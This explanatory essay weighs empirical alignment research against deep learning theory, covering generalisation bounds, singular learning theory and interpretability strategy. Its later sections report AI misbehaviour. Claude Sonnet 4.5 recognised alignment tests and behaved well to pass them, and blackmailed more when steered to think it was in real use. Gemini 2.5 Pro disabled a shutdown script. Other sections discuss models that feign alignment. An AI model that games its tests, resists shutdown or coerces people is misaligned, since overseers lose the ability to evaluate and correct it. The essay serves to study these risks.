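# Why empirical alignment researchers doubt that deep learning theory will arrive in time

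## What empirical alignment researchers believe, and Anthropic's 2023 statement of it

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Today's leading systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters. In deep learning, these parameters start at random values, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them so that the network does slightly better on its training data. This works very well, but nobody can yet explain in detail why, or predict with confidence how a trained network will behave on inputs unlike those it learned from. Researchers call that behaviour generalisation. It is central to much of the alignment problem, because a system that passes every test its developers run may still behave badly in a situation they never thought to test.

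One question is whether people must understand deep learning mathematically before they can make it safe, and if so, whether there is time. Deep learning theory is the search for mathematical accounts of why neural networks learn what they learn and how they behave on new inputs. One such theory that has attracted alignment researchers is singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian learning that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Neural networks are such models, and supporters of SLT hope to use it to predict which of the many solutions that fit the training data a network will learn.

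Many researchers who work on alignment by experiment do not expect a theory of deep learning to mature soon enough to help. They think that progress needs feedback from real systems, that theory has so far been of little practical use, and that very capable AI may come first. Most of them work on prosaic alignment, which assumes that developers will build advanced AI with roughly today's methods. If so, today's models are early versions of advanced AI and worth studying. But the assumption doesn't by itself favour experiment, because someone could accept it and still study theoretically what today's training methods would produce at a larger scale.

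### The argument from contact with real systems

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, states that argument fully in its 2023 essay *Core views on AI safety*. The essay starts by claiming that, in science and engineering generally, rapid progress is hard without close contact with the object of study, and that researchers usually need some "ground truth" against which to check their ideas repeatedly. In AI safety, Anthropic gets its ground truth mainly from experiments in which researchers train a model, measure what it does, change something and repeat.

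There are a great many possible AI systems, ways for them to fail and techniques that might prevent the failures, and Anthropic doubts that anyone can navigate them by reasoning alone. People who try will probably focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. For the same reason, the company treats its own research plans as short-term bets that it expects to revise.

A footnote gives an example of each mistake. According to Anthropic, researchers long and widely assumed on theoretical grounds that local minima might stop neural networks from learning. Training reduces a network's error in small steps, so a network could get stuck at a local minimum, a setting of the parameters from which every small step increases the error, even if much better settings exist further away. Large networks learned anyway. Researchers did not expect adversarial examples, which are inputs that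 a network gets badly wrong after someone alters them very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice.

This is weak evidence. It consists of two cases, chosen by people who already held the conclusion, and a fair test would also count the times theory was right. It also counts only against theory that isn't corrected by experiment, not against a theorist who derives a prediction and then checks it on trained networks. Still, the example shows that plausible reasoning about neural networks can go wrong in both directions at once, and that people discovered this by training networks.

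Researchers at other companies reason similarly. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI describes learning from the gradual release of its models "rather than just theoretical principles". Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls the study of deep learning largely an experimental science in *An Alien Mind*. Even the company's biggest training runs, he writes, are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

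Anthropic argues that safety research needs an organisation able to work on frontier models, the most capable ones of the day, though it grants that one could imagine doing the work on small, weak models. Its reasons are that large models differ qualitatively from small ones, sometimes after sudden changes, and that the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also need a capable model before anyone can try them. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model judges and corrects outputs against a written list of principles, and in debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a judge reach the right answer. And if large future models are dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models. Anthropic concedes that research on frontier models may speed up the technology it is meant to make safe.

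That is a convenient conclusion for a company that builds and sells such models, and readers said so. In the forum discussion of Anthropic's essay, one critic used its premise to argue against building larger models. The critic cited three-digit addition, where accuracy had jumped from almost nothing to about 80% after a slight increase in model size. If capabilities can appear like that and nobody knows why, the critic argued, then building larger models means waiting for dangerous capabilities to appear the same way, and a prudent empiricist would stop scaling and work out what had changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. An Anthropic employee replied to a similar worry that even the abrupt changes tend to take place over tenfold increases in computing power, but would not rule out faster ones. The critic makes a good point about the pace of scaling, but it doesn't support the claim that theory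 must come first, because the study the critic wanted is itself experimental.

### Room for theory, and a bet on understanding

Anthropic argues in the essay that empirically grounded work will matter most. It still sees a role for theoretical and conceptual research, and adds that good experiments often make better theory possible.

Anthropic also does not assume that trial and error will be enough. It describes three scenarios for how hard alignment could be. In the optimistic one, existing methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers) are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one, and safety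 researchers should prove that such systems can't be controlled and raise the alarm.

The essay gives no probabilities. In the forum discussion, an Anthropic employee said that opinion inside the company averaged out to a roughly even spread over the three scenarios, with no real empirical evidence yet to shift it, and called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying". The employee said that much of the research still addressed easier cases because gains take less effort there, and because researchers learn a lot by trying the crudest method first (prompting), then the next crudest (fine-tuning), and seeing where each one fails. Another commenter objected that an even spread over three scenarios leaves room to justify almost any programme.

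For the harder part of the intermediate range, Anthropic thought its best hope was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Anthropic called this a "big, risky bet" and hoped that researchers might one day inspect a model as programmers review code, and either find the unsafe parts or give strong guarantees that there are none. This is also an ambitious attempt to understand neural networks, but interpretability researchers study one particular trained network, while deep learning theorists look for general laws about what training produces.

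Anthropic was also studying generalisation empirically. When a model acts like a deceptive AI, it may be repeating a nearly identical passage from its training data, or deception may have become part of its concept of an AI assistant. Anthropic's researchers were developing ways to trace outputs back to the training data to find out which. A mature theory of deep learning would also have to explain which of these is happening.

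### When today's models mislead

Anthropic concedes in the essay what is most awkward for this programme, that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Suppose a model has aims its developers would reject, and is capable enough to recognise a test and see that good behaviour will get it deployed. It would pass the test, and so would an aligned model, so passing any number of such tests wouldn't help developers tell which one they had. Feedback from today's models would then be plentiful but nearly worthless on the point that matters most. A commenter on the essay concluded, as a supporter of theory would, that the case for an alignment method can't rest on a run of good results and should instead be an explanation, worked out in advance, of why the method will stay safe.

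Anthropic has two answers. The first is interpretability, which might reveal that a model is only pretending to be aligned even when its behaviour is perfect. The company thought that distinguishing such a model from an aligned one was nearly impossible by other means but "merely very difficult" with interpretability. The second is to deliberately train dangerous properties such as deception into small models and study them there. Researchers call these models "model organisms", a term from biology. In the discussion, an Anthropic employee added that a model may attempt deception before it can deceive well, so researchers could detect the tendency in small models, or in large ones early in training. Researchers might also deliberately weaken a model's supervision, see whether misalignment develops, and track how the result changes with the model's ability. In the best case, the company wrote,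 this work would produce detailed quantitative models of how such tendencies vary with scale. Those quantitative models would be a theory of sorts, though fitted to data rather than derived from principles.

By 2026 there was some evidence on how far these answers reach. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool made from two copies of a language model. One copy turns an internal activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The researchers train the pair to make the rebuilt activation match the original. When Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers supported these findings with independent methods.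 A purely behavioural test can miss such cases. But the training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so it doesn't guarantee that a description is faithful, and the tool may have missed other unspoken thoughts.

Model organisms have a different weakness, which is that researchers plant the fault themselves and so know what to look for. Whether a planted fault resembles one that arises on its own in a stronger model is again a question about generalisation. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic reported that interpretability evidence now appears in all its recent system cards (the reports it publishes with new models), but that it had used model organisms to attack its own alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended.

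Anthropic's own researchers disagree mildly about how reassuring this is. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, is more hopeful. He reports that simple interventions made the company's models markedly better aligned over the second half of 2025, as judged by an automated auditor that tries to provoke misbehaviour. He adds that this is still alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, gives that caveat more weight. He thinks current models are pretty well aligned but that this is little evidence about the hard cases, since the misaligned models so far have been easy to catch, often writing out their bad reasoning in plain view. He worries most about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which rewards gathering resources and influence. At the start of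 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from such training at 20 to 25%, and he thinks the field has barely encountered the problem yet.

Hubinger answers the objection by arguing that interpretability can continue to provide feedback. A more capable model may get better at acting aligned in a test, but it's less clear that it gets better at not thinking about what it is doing. This is plausible but not yet demonstrated. He also wants researchers to become much better at predicting how a training method will generalise, because developers may one day have to get a training run right without being able to check the result. Deep learning theory promises such predictions, but Hubinger, an empiricist, would pursue them mainly through model organisms and by tracing behaviour to training data.

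OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident that gives both sides some support. Limited internal use of a long-running model exposed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. Its staff learned something they had not foreseen by using a real system, as the empiricists would expect. The other side can reply that the earlier tests missed the failures, and that staff could learn from them only because they were visible.

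Since 2023, Anthropic has kept its empirical approach but scaled down its bet on full understanding. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" that interpretability might succeed before models became overwhelmingly powerful. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may stop being a dependable way to catch problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. A team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and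 colleagues, 2025).

Pachocki reports the same trend at OpenAI, which has mainly relied on reading models' written reasoning to check how they generalise. He says there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation and that one is unlikely soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. He infers that the ability to test alignment methods empirically is now arguably more important than the methods themselves, though by his own account the tools for testing them are getting less reliable.

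## What deep learning theory has delivered so far

People have tried for decades to explain neural networks mathematically, but those who build AI systems have made little use of the results. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, said in 2023 that progress in deep learning has been empirical. Even the optimistic *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that engineers still rely on training methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. How far this record counts against theory in alignment depends on why theory has disappointed. Theory's best-known failure concerns generalisation.

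### Generalisation bounds and how they failed

From the mid-1980s, theorists of machine learning mainly tried to prove generalisation bounds, which are guarantees of the form

error on new data ≤ error on training data + complexity term.

The complexity term grows with the richness of the hypothesis class (all the functions the learning method could produce) and shrinks as the number of training examples grows. The guarantee holds with high probability, provided the new data come from the same source as the training data. Intuitively, if a method could fit almost any dataset, its fit to one dataset is weak evidence that it will do well on new data.

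Theorists favoured two measures of how rich a class of functions is. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in the class can fit random labels on the training inputs. Lawrence Chan (2026) recalls in *The paper that killed deep learning theory* that the VC results, taken at face value, implied that a network with even 100,000 parameters should be useless outside its training data. But by the mid-2010s, the best image classifiers were networks with tens of millions of parameters. Chan, an AI safety researcher who was then a student, remembers cautious optimism that theorists would find some sense in which these networks were simple and use it to derive useful bounds.

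Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, damaged that hope with a simple experiment. They took CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, replaced all the labels with random ones, and trained ordinary image networks without changing the training settings. Nothing connected the images to their labels, so a network could only memorise them. An Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters still scored 100% in training and 9.78% on the test, no better than chance. With the true labels, the same network scored 100% in training and 85.75% on the test. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a bigger network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels.

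This rules out any useful bound whose complexity term depends only on the network and the training algorithm. Both were the same in the two CIFAR10 runs, so the term is the same too. It must be at least 0.9 to cover the run with random labels, so it can't explain why the error was only about 14% with the true labels. Rademacher complexity does especially badly because it measures the ability to fit random labels.

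The researchers couldn't explain the good results by regularisation either, meaning techniques that discourage complicated solutions, such as a penalty on large parameters. When they switched off the techniques they were testing, Inception's test accuracy fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates the puzzle in much the same form a decade later: if these networks were effectively a simple class, random labels should have produced a high training error, but they didn't.

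Theorists responded with bounds that also accounted for the effects of training, such as how far the parameters move from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked whether such bounds shrink as the training set grows. They trained a five-layer network on increasing numbers of handwritten digits. With m examples, its test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43, but the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68 because the parameters moved further when there was more data to fit. This problem was less severe when they trained on larger batches.

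Nagarajan and Kolter also proved a more general result about uniform convergence, the technique behind nearly all of these bounds. A uniform convergence bound has to cover the largest gap between training and test error for any function in the class, including functions that this training run did not produce. Theorists can tighten the bound by removing irrelevant functions from the class. Nagarajan and Kolter kept only the functions that the training algorithm produces, all with a test error below some small ε. In three constructed cases, a linear classifier and two wide networks, the bound on the gap was still at least 1 − ε, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. This requires the class to include a function that is right almost everywhere but wrong on nearly all of one particular training set. They explain that such functions have decision boundaries that are simple overall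 but have microscopic irregularities.

Chan's companion post, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), treats this as conclusive. That goes a little far, because the proof covers constructed examples, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation.

### The reply that theorists already had the answer

A commenter on Chan's first post objected that a standard 2014 textbook already covered bounds that avoid the random-label result. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes that case at length. In his preferred approach, one gives every possible function h a prior weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then for n examples and errors between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

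test error of h ≤ training error of h + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n].

The penalty now depends on the solution that training found, not on how many others the network could represent. If P gives more weight to functions that a short program can produce, log 1/P(h) is at most roughly the size of the compressed network in bits, times log 2. To compute the bound, a researcher trains a network, measures its training error, then compresses the network and checks the file size.

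An invented example shows how this separates the two runs of Zhang and colleagues. Suppose a network trained on a million examples makes no training errors and compresses to 100,000 bits. The penalty is about 0.19, so the network should get at most about 19% of new cases wrong. A network that has memorised a million random labels from ten classes contains those labels, so it will almost never compress below about 3.3 million bits. Its penalty is about 1.07, so the bound allows any error rate.

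PAC-Bayes bounds refine this idea by using a distribution of good solutions, which reduces the number of bits. Researchers have used such methods to get informative guarantees for models with billions of parameters. Wilson also reproduces the supposed oddities of deep learning in much simpler models. For example, a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term fits simple data with a simple curve, but can also fit pure noise perfectly.

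Chan still thinks the two papers are damning for the older PAC-Bayes and uniform-convergence approaches. Nagarajan and Kolter did find that PAC-Bayes bounds were nearly useless in the cases they constructed, but a method can fail in those cases and still give an informative bound for a real network that compresses well. Wilson seems right that generalisation is less mysterious than it looked in 2016.

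Such a bound is of limited help with alignment, though, because it covers only the average error on new data from the same source as the training data. It doesn't cover unfamiliar situations or rule out rare but serious failures. It also doesn't explain why training finds compressible solutions. Simon and colleagues think explaining this will require a close study of the training process.

### Learning mechanics and its best application

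The theory that Simon and colleagues see emerging is less concerned with guarantees. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with physics, and want it to predict average, aggregate quantities accurately and to face constant testing by experiment. They offer five lines of evidence that it is on its way:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. If one removes all the nonlinear steps, for example, one can show that training picks up the strongest patterns in the data first, and real networks also often learn simple functions before complex ones.
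- Networks become easier to analyse in certain limits, such as infinite width (the number of neurons in each layer).
- Some aggregate quantities follow simple laws. A model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, falls as a power of computing power, data and model size.
- Theorists have begun to understand hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training.
- Networks with different designs, or with different training data, often develop similar internal representations, which suggests a common explanation.

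Some of this is stronger evidence that there is something to explain than that anyone can explain it. For instance, Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents of the scaling laws in realistic settings.

The work on hyperparameters has been the most useful. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment during training. Under the usual setup, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so the best value for a small model is wrong for a large one. Greg Yang and his collaborators wrote the learning rate as a constant times the width raised to some power, did the same for other settings, and asked which powers keep training stable but still effective as the width goes to infinity. In that limit, every workable choice either freezes the network's internal features or lets them keep changing as it learns. Maximal update parameterisation,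 or muP, is the choice that keeps them changing. With muP, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant across widths in tests on transformers, the type of network behind language models. Engineers can therefore tune a small, cheap model and reuse its settings on a large one. But the theory describes an infinite limit, and it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at realistic widths.

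Chan (2026), in *Quick Paper Review*, was not persuaded. He wrote that, outside perhaps three or four research groups, independent AI safety researchers had "long since given up" on a theory of deep learning, though this was an insider's impression rather than a survey result. His main complaint was that the applications were weak for such a confident title. He thought learning mechanics had mostly led to further work in the same field, which explained facts that people already knew. Chan counted muP as the notable exception, but thought that people could have derived it by experiment or from a toy model. Deep learning engineers had also told him that the academic theories were not useful in practice for large language models. He added that even a successful learning mechanics would not reveal the algorithm inside any particular network, so nobody could use it to audit one.

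One commenter replied that theorists had done impressive work, and that its failure to connect with the best models suggested they lacked a theory of data. Chan answered that theory had already been sophisticated and unhelpful in 2016. He thought much simpler toy models of how networks pack many features into few neurons had arguably achieved more than all of deep learning theory, since at least one leading company uses tools that grew out of them.

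Within days he partly changed his mind. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, Chan (2026) explains that he had associated work on infinite-width networks with the neural tangent kernel, a limit in which each parameter moves so little that the network never learns new features. Theorists can analyse this limit well, but real networks don't learn that way. In mean-field theory, they scale the network differently, so that the parameters move substantially and the network does learn features. Chan had known of this for two-layer networks and had thought muP was the achievement of one brilliant individual. He then learned that Yang had built on earlier work, at Google Brain, on how signals travel through deep networks. So in at least one tradition, theorists had built on each other's results and made predictions that experiments confirmed.

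That weakens the claim that theory never delivers anything, but it does little to answer the doubt about safety. When a commenter said that muP only keeps the numbers inside a network at a sensible size, Chan agreed that muP was probably not relevant to safety by itself. He also still thought that nobody had established why training large networks produces solutions that generalise.

### Singular learning theory

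Supporters of SLT aim at that question more directly. Much of their research comes from Timaeus, a nonprofit whose founders, Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, describe their approach in The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*. In Bayesian learning, which SLT describes, one doesn't choose a single setting of the parameters but spreads probability over all of them and shifts it towards those that fit the data. A region of settings can end up with a lot of probability because its best setting fits very well, or because a great many of its settings fit almost as well as the best one. Watanabe's free energy formula describes the trade-off:

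F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average training loss at the best setting in the region, and λ is the learning coefficient, a measure of the solution's effective complexity. F is the negative logarithm of the region's probability, up to a constant that is the same for all regions, so the region with the lowest F is the most probable.

λ is defined by the volume of settings in the region whose loss is within ε of the best, which shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero. In classical statistical models, every change to the parameters changes the model's behaviour, and λ is half the number of parameters, which would be an enormous penalty for a large network. But many changes to a neural network's parameters don't affect its behaviour. For instance, if a neuron always outputs zero, the parameters that later layers apply to its output can take any value.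 A network with many such free directions has a much lower λ than its size suggests.

Suppose that solution A has L = 0.012 and λ = 20, and solution B has L = 0.010 and λ = 60. B fits the data better but is more complex. With natural logarithms, the formula gives:

| Training examples | F for A | F for B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 120 + 184 = 304 | 100 + 553 = 653 | A |
| 1,000,000 | 12,000 + 276 = 12,276 | 10,000 + 829 = 10,829 | B |

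The more accurate solution, B, becomes more probable than the simpler one only above about 250,000 examples. Because F is a logarithm, even a modest difference in F means a large difference in probability, so at 10,000 examples B has practically no probability.

If A and B had the same loss, A would win at any dataset size. This case matters most for alignment. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, points out that two models can reach the same training loss in different ways, and that even models that behave identically in training can diverge in deployment. An aligned model and one that only pretends to be aligned might do so. Developers would therefore like to know which of the two training favours, and how to choose data that favours the aligned one. The formula helps them reason about this, but the simpler solution need not be the aligned one.

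*Distilling singular learning theory* notes that Watanabe proved the core theorems rigorously, but that their meaning for modern deep learning and alignment remains speculative. One difficulty is that SLT describes Bayesian learning, while developers train networks by gradient descent. In the discussion of Chan's second post, a supporter of SLT agreed that it doesn't explain why gradient descent generalises. It shows only that very large models need not generalise badly, though the supporter expected later work to narrow the gap. Another difficulty is that the formula is an approximation that becomes exact as n grows. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that for networks with many parameters the error can be very large at realistic amounts of data. Supporters reply that physicists routinely use such approximations successfully, and that experiments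 are needed to find where they hold. A critic in *my criticism of singular learning theory* accepts the technical results but doubts that SLT can reveal much about generalisation at the fine-grained level that matters.

### Whether SLT is useful

A theory can make correct predictions without being useful. In the comments under Olli Järviniemi's *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (2024), two researchers debated whether this is true of singular learning theory (SLT). The defender, a mathematician involved in Timaeus's research, argued that the learning coefficient was the obvious thing to measure when many models have the same low loss and the same high safety scores. The sceptic granted that SLT had made some non-trivial correct predictions, but argued that ordinary experiments could have answered all the relevant questions in those cases, so the work did not show that SLT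 would help where experiments can't.

The defender thought this was the wrong standard. He argued that experiments confirming a fundamental theory support far more conclusions than isolated experiments do, and that the machine learning literature is full of one-off results that led nowhere. He also gave an example of a less obvious prediction he had made in 2023, when he used the free energy formula to predict stages of training in which the loss barely changes while the learning coefficient falls. Timaeus then found one such stage in small language models and two in transformers trained on a simple regression task. A researcher who watched only the loss would arguably have missed them.

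As the defender says, a theory with confirmed predictions deserves more trust in new cases than a collection of unconnected findings. But the new cases here are very different from the ones studied so far. One of the studies he described tracked how attention heads (components that move information between words) became specialised during the training of a language model with three million parameters. The result is about how the model developed, but alignment researchers need predictions about its behaviour.

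When the defender asked what would change his mind, the sceptic wrote that he would update substantially if SLT notably improved people's ability to predict how models behave downstream, even in a limited range of cases. The defender accepted that SLT's practical value was still unproven. Hoogland described similar goals in AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024). He hoped that a better-developed SLT would one day help people judge when a safety test predicts behaviour in deployment, and detect a model that is planning to turn on its overseers.

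The two disagreed less than it seems. The sceptic thought that without substantial scientific advances, researchers were unlikely to improve much on simple methods for countering a model that schemes against its developers, because nobody has such a model to experiment on. So he had reason to want better theory, and his main doubt was whether this kind of research would supply it.

Hoogland argues from history that it might. Engineers of the early 1800s improved steam engines by tinkering, without understanding heat. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steam packet at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, and also asked for research into how engines behave at higher pressures. Thermodynamics later supplied the explanation. Hoogland compares today's safety evaluations to the pressure tests, and argues that they won't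 be enough as AI systems enter conditions nobody has met before.

Hoogland's history also partly supports the empiricists. The committee could recommend valves and pressure tests without any theory of heat, which by his dating took another two to five decades to arrive. Engineers could wait for it because each explosion killed a limited number of people, and the survivors could build better boilers.

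## Why DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on full reverse-engineering

Many interpretability researchers used to aim for ambitious reverse-engineering, a near-complete account of the algorithms inside a network. Their work is experimental, but their setbacks are relevant to deep learning theory because ambitious reverse-engineering rested on the same bet, that deep understanding should come first and that uses would follow. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made this bet and abandoned it in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

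Nanda had explained his change of mind earlier that year in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. He entered the field having always heard that neural networks were inscrutable and that deep learning had no useful theory. Then he learned that researchers had found individual neurons in image models that detected curves. Later he studied the parameters of a small network that had learned modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock) and worked out that it was using Fourier transforms and trigonometry. It seemed possible to go on like this until people understood everything important in a model. Nanda still thinks that was worth trying, but large models turned out to be much messier. He used to see a small chance that interpretability would be an enormous success, and now sees a high chance that it will be a "medium big deal".

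To guarantee by reverse-engineering that a model isn't deceptive, researchers would have to understand so much of it that the unexplained remainder couldn't contain any deception. Nanda no longer expects them to understand that much, though he doubts that anything else could provide such a guarantee either.

Nanda and colleagues name several obstacles. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition, so each neuron takes part in many concepts. When researchers disable one component, others often compensate, so it's hard to tell what the disabled one did. Models also increasingly work in many steps and use outside tools, which leaves far more to explain than a single pass through the network.

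### Judging research by tasks

The team now starts from an intermediate goal, which it calls a North Star, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. Researchers can't try this on future models yet, so they choose a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the goal that uses today's models. In this case, they might take a current model that behaves well because it recognises tests and try to suppress that recognition. The team judges a proxy task by whether success at it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal.

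They then start with the simplest techniques, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only when those fail. Researchers may still follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally about two weeks. After that, they should look for a task that confirms what they think they have found. If there isn't one, they should move on, though they can extend the time once.

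This leaves room for research aimed at understanding, because the task can be a prediction that might turn out false. For example, members of the team had claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply, and it does. A theorist could meet the same standard. Timaeus confirmed a prediction about hidden stages of training, which would count as evidence that SLT is right about something, but Nanda's team would also want a reason to think those stages matter for safety.

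Good results on a proxy task can also mislead. A lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, would do very well on a benchmark full of them but miss real strategic deception. The team tries to address this by repeatedly asking how a method might succeed at the task without achieving the goal. Answering that takes judgement about models nobody has seen yet, so the approach only reduces the problem of generalisation.

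### A year of sparse autoencoders

The team came to work this way partly because it was disappointed by its own research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which it pursued for much of 2024. SAEs split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept a person could recognise. The team judged its SAEs by how accurately they could rebuild the original activations from a given number of active features.

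The scores improved, but nobody knew what the improvement meant. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable but was unrealistic, and the team couldn't say how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

The team learned more about SAEs by trying to use them. One test involved probes, simple classifiers that detect a particular concept in a model's activations. The team expected probes built on a few SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, because the features were supposed to be meaningful, but they mostly didn't. In one experiment, researchers looked for harmful requests combined with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Even when a jailbreak worked, the model still represented the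 request as harmful in its activations, and a simple probe could detect this. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the reported detection rate of 99.9% was technically right but less impressive than it sounded, because people had not yet had much chance to attack such probes.

SAEs did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. Researchers used them to discover, for example, that a model has features that are active when it can recall facts about the person or thing under discussion. In an exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other teams to find it. One team with an SAE won so quickly that its member in New York had finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work. Nanda and colleagues admire this exercise but think it was flawed because the teams could look through training data that included obviously suspicious documents,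 so some solutions amounted to a clever search of that data.

The team's account is a retrospective, not a controlled comparison, but it complicates the empiricists' argument about feedback. Reconstruction error gave the team feedback from real models all along, but the team still learned little because it couldn't connect that number to any use. Theorists are in much the same position when they tighten a generalisation bound that remains too loose to apply.

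### Two successes for simple methods

The post's main example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda and colleagues report that the measured rate of misalignment unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic then built a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. They took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, roughly one saying that it was in a test and one saying that it was talking to a real user. When they subtracted it during the alignment tests, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better, despite years of work on them.

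Nanda and colleagues point out that the vector may have contained more than awareness of being tested. If part of it had to do with misbehaviour, subtracting it could itself have made Sonnet misbehave, and we could learn little about Sonnet from the 8%. They don't think this happened, but they also report that several other vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without leading it to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours the tests are designed to detect. The result therefore depends on the choice of vector, and it's hard to know which result reflects how the model would really behave without knowing what each vector represents. Partial understanding was enough to show that the original score of 0% was untrustworthy, but perhaps not to establish the true rate.

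The case also doesn't fully fit the new method, because Lindsey's team didn't begin with a proxy task. They steered the model towards thinking it was in real use to see what would happen, and found that it blackmailed more. Lindsey considers objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. Nanda and colleagues accept this as an exception because, they say, Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and is among the first to look inside each new Anthropic model.

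Their other example is one of their own investigations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that asking for the next problem would lead to its being shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion behind what looked like self-preservation, because the model couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They didn't need to examine the model's internals to work this out. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted with the clearer prompt, so confusion doesn't explain every such case.

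Gemini's written reasoning was informative because the text showed what was confusing the model, which may not be true of newer models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, researchers who start with the simplest method will more often have to move on to harder ones.

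### The replies from curiosity

Nanda and colleagues think the next researcher to choose a project will probably achieve more by working on tasks. They don't say everyone should stop pursuing full reverse-engineering, and they can't rule out that it would work with more time and investment. They also grant that undirected research may produce a larger share of the great breakthroughs. Members of the team disagree about how much of this work the field needs. They would welcome a complex method from ambitious reverse-engineering or SLT if it verifiably works.

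Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected in the comments that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important science. He argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, certainly not before they had the theories, and that it would have been worse if they had considered only plans they expected to work within ten years. Ngo wants more research that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that would let people know in advance if it had solved the problem. He thinks piecemeal methods can reduce risk, but only with luck, and that some do harm.

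Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work. He thinks that methods such as monitoring a model's reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps nobody will know that beforehand. He thinks any line of work might backfire, including fundamental science, but he expects the incremental methods to be clearly good overall. He also said that what Ngo calls engineering includes a great deal of what most people call science.

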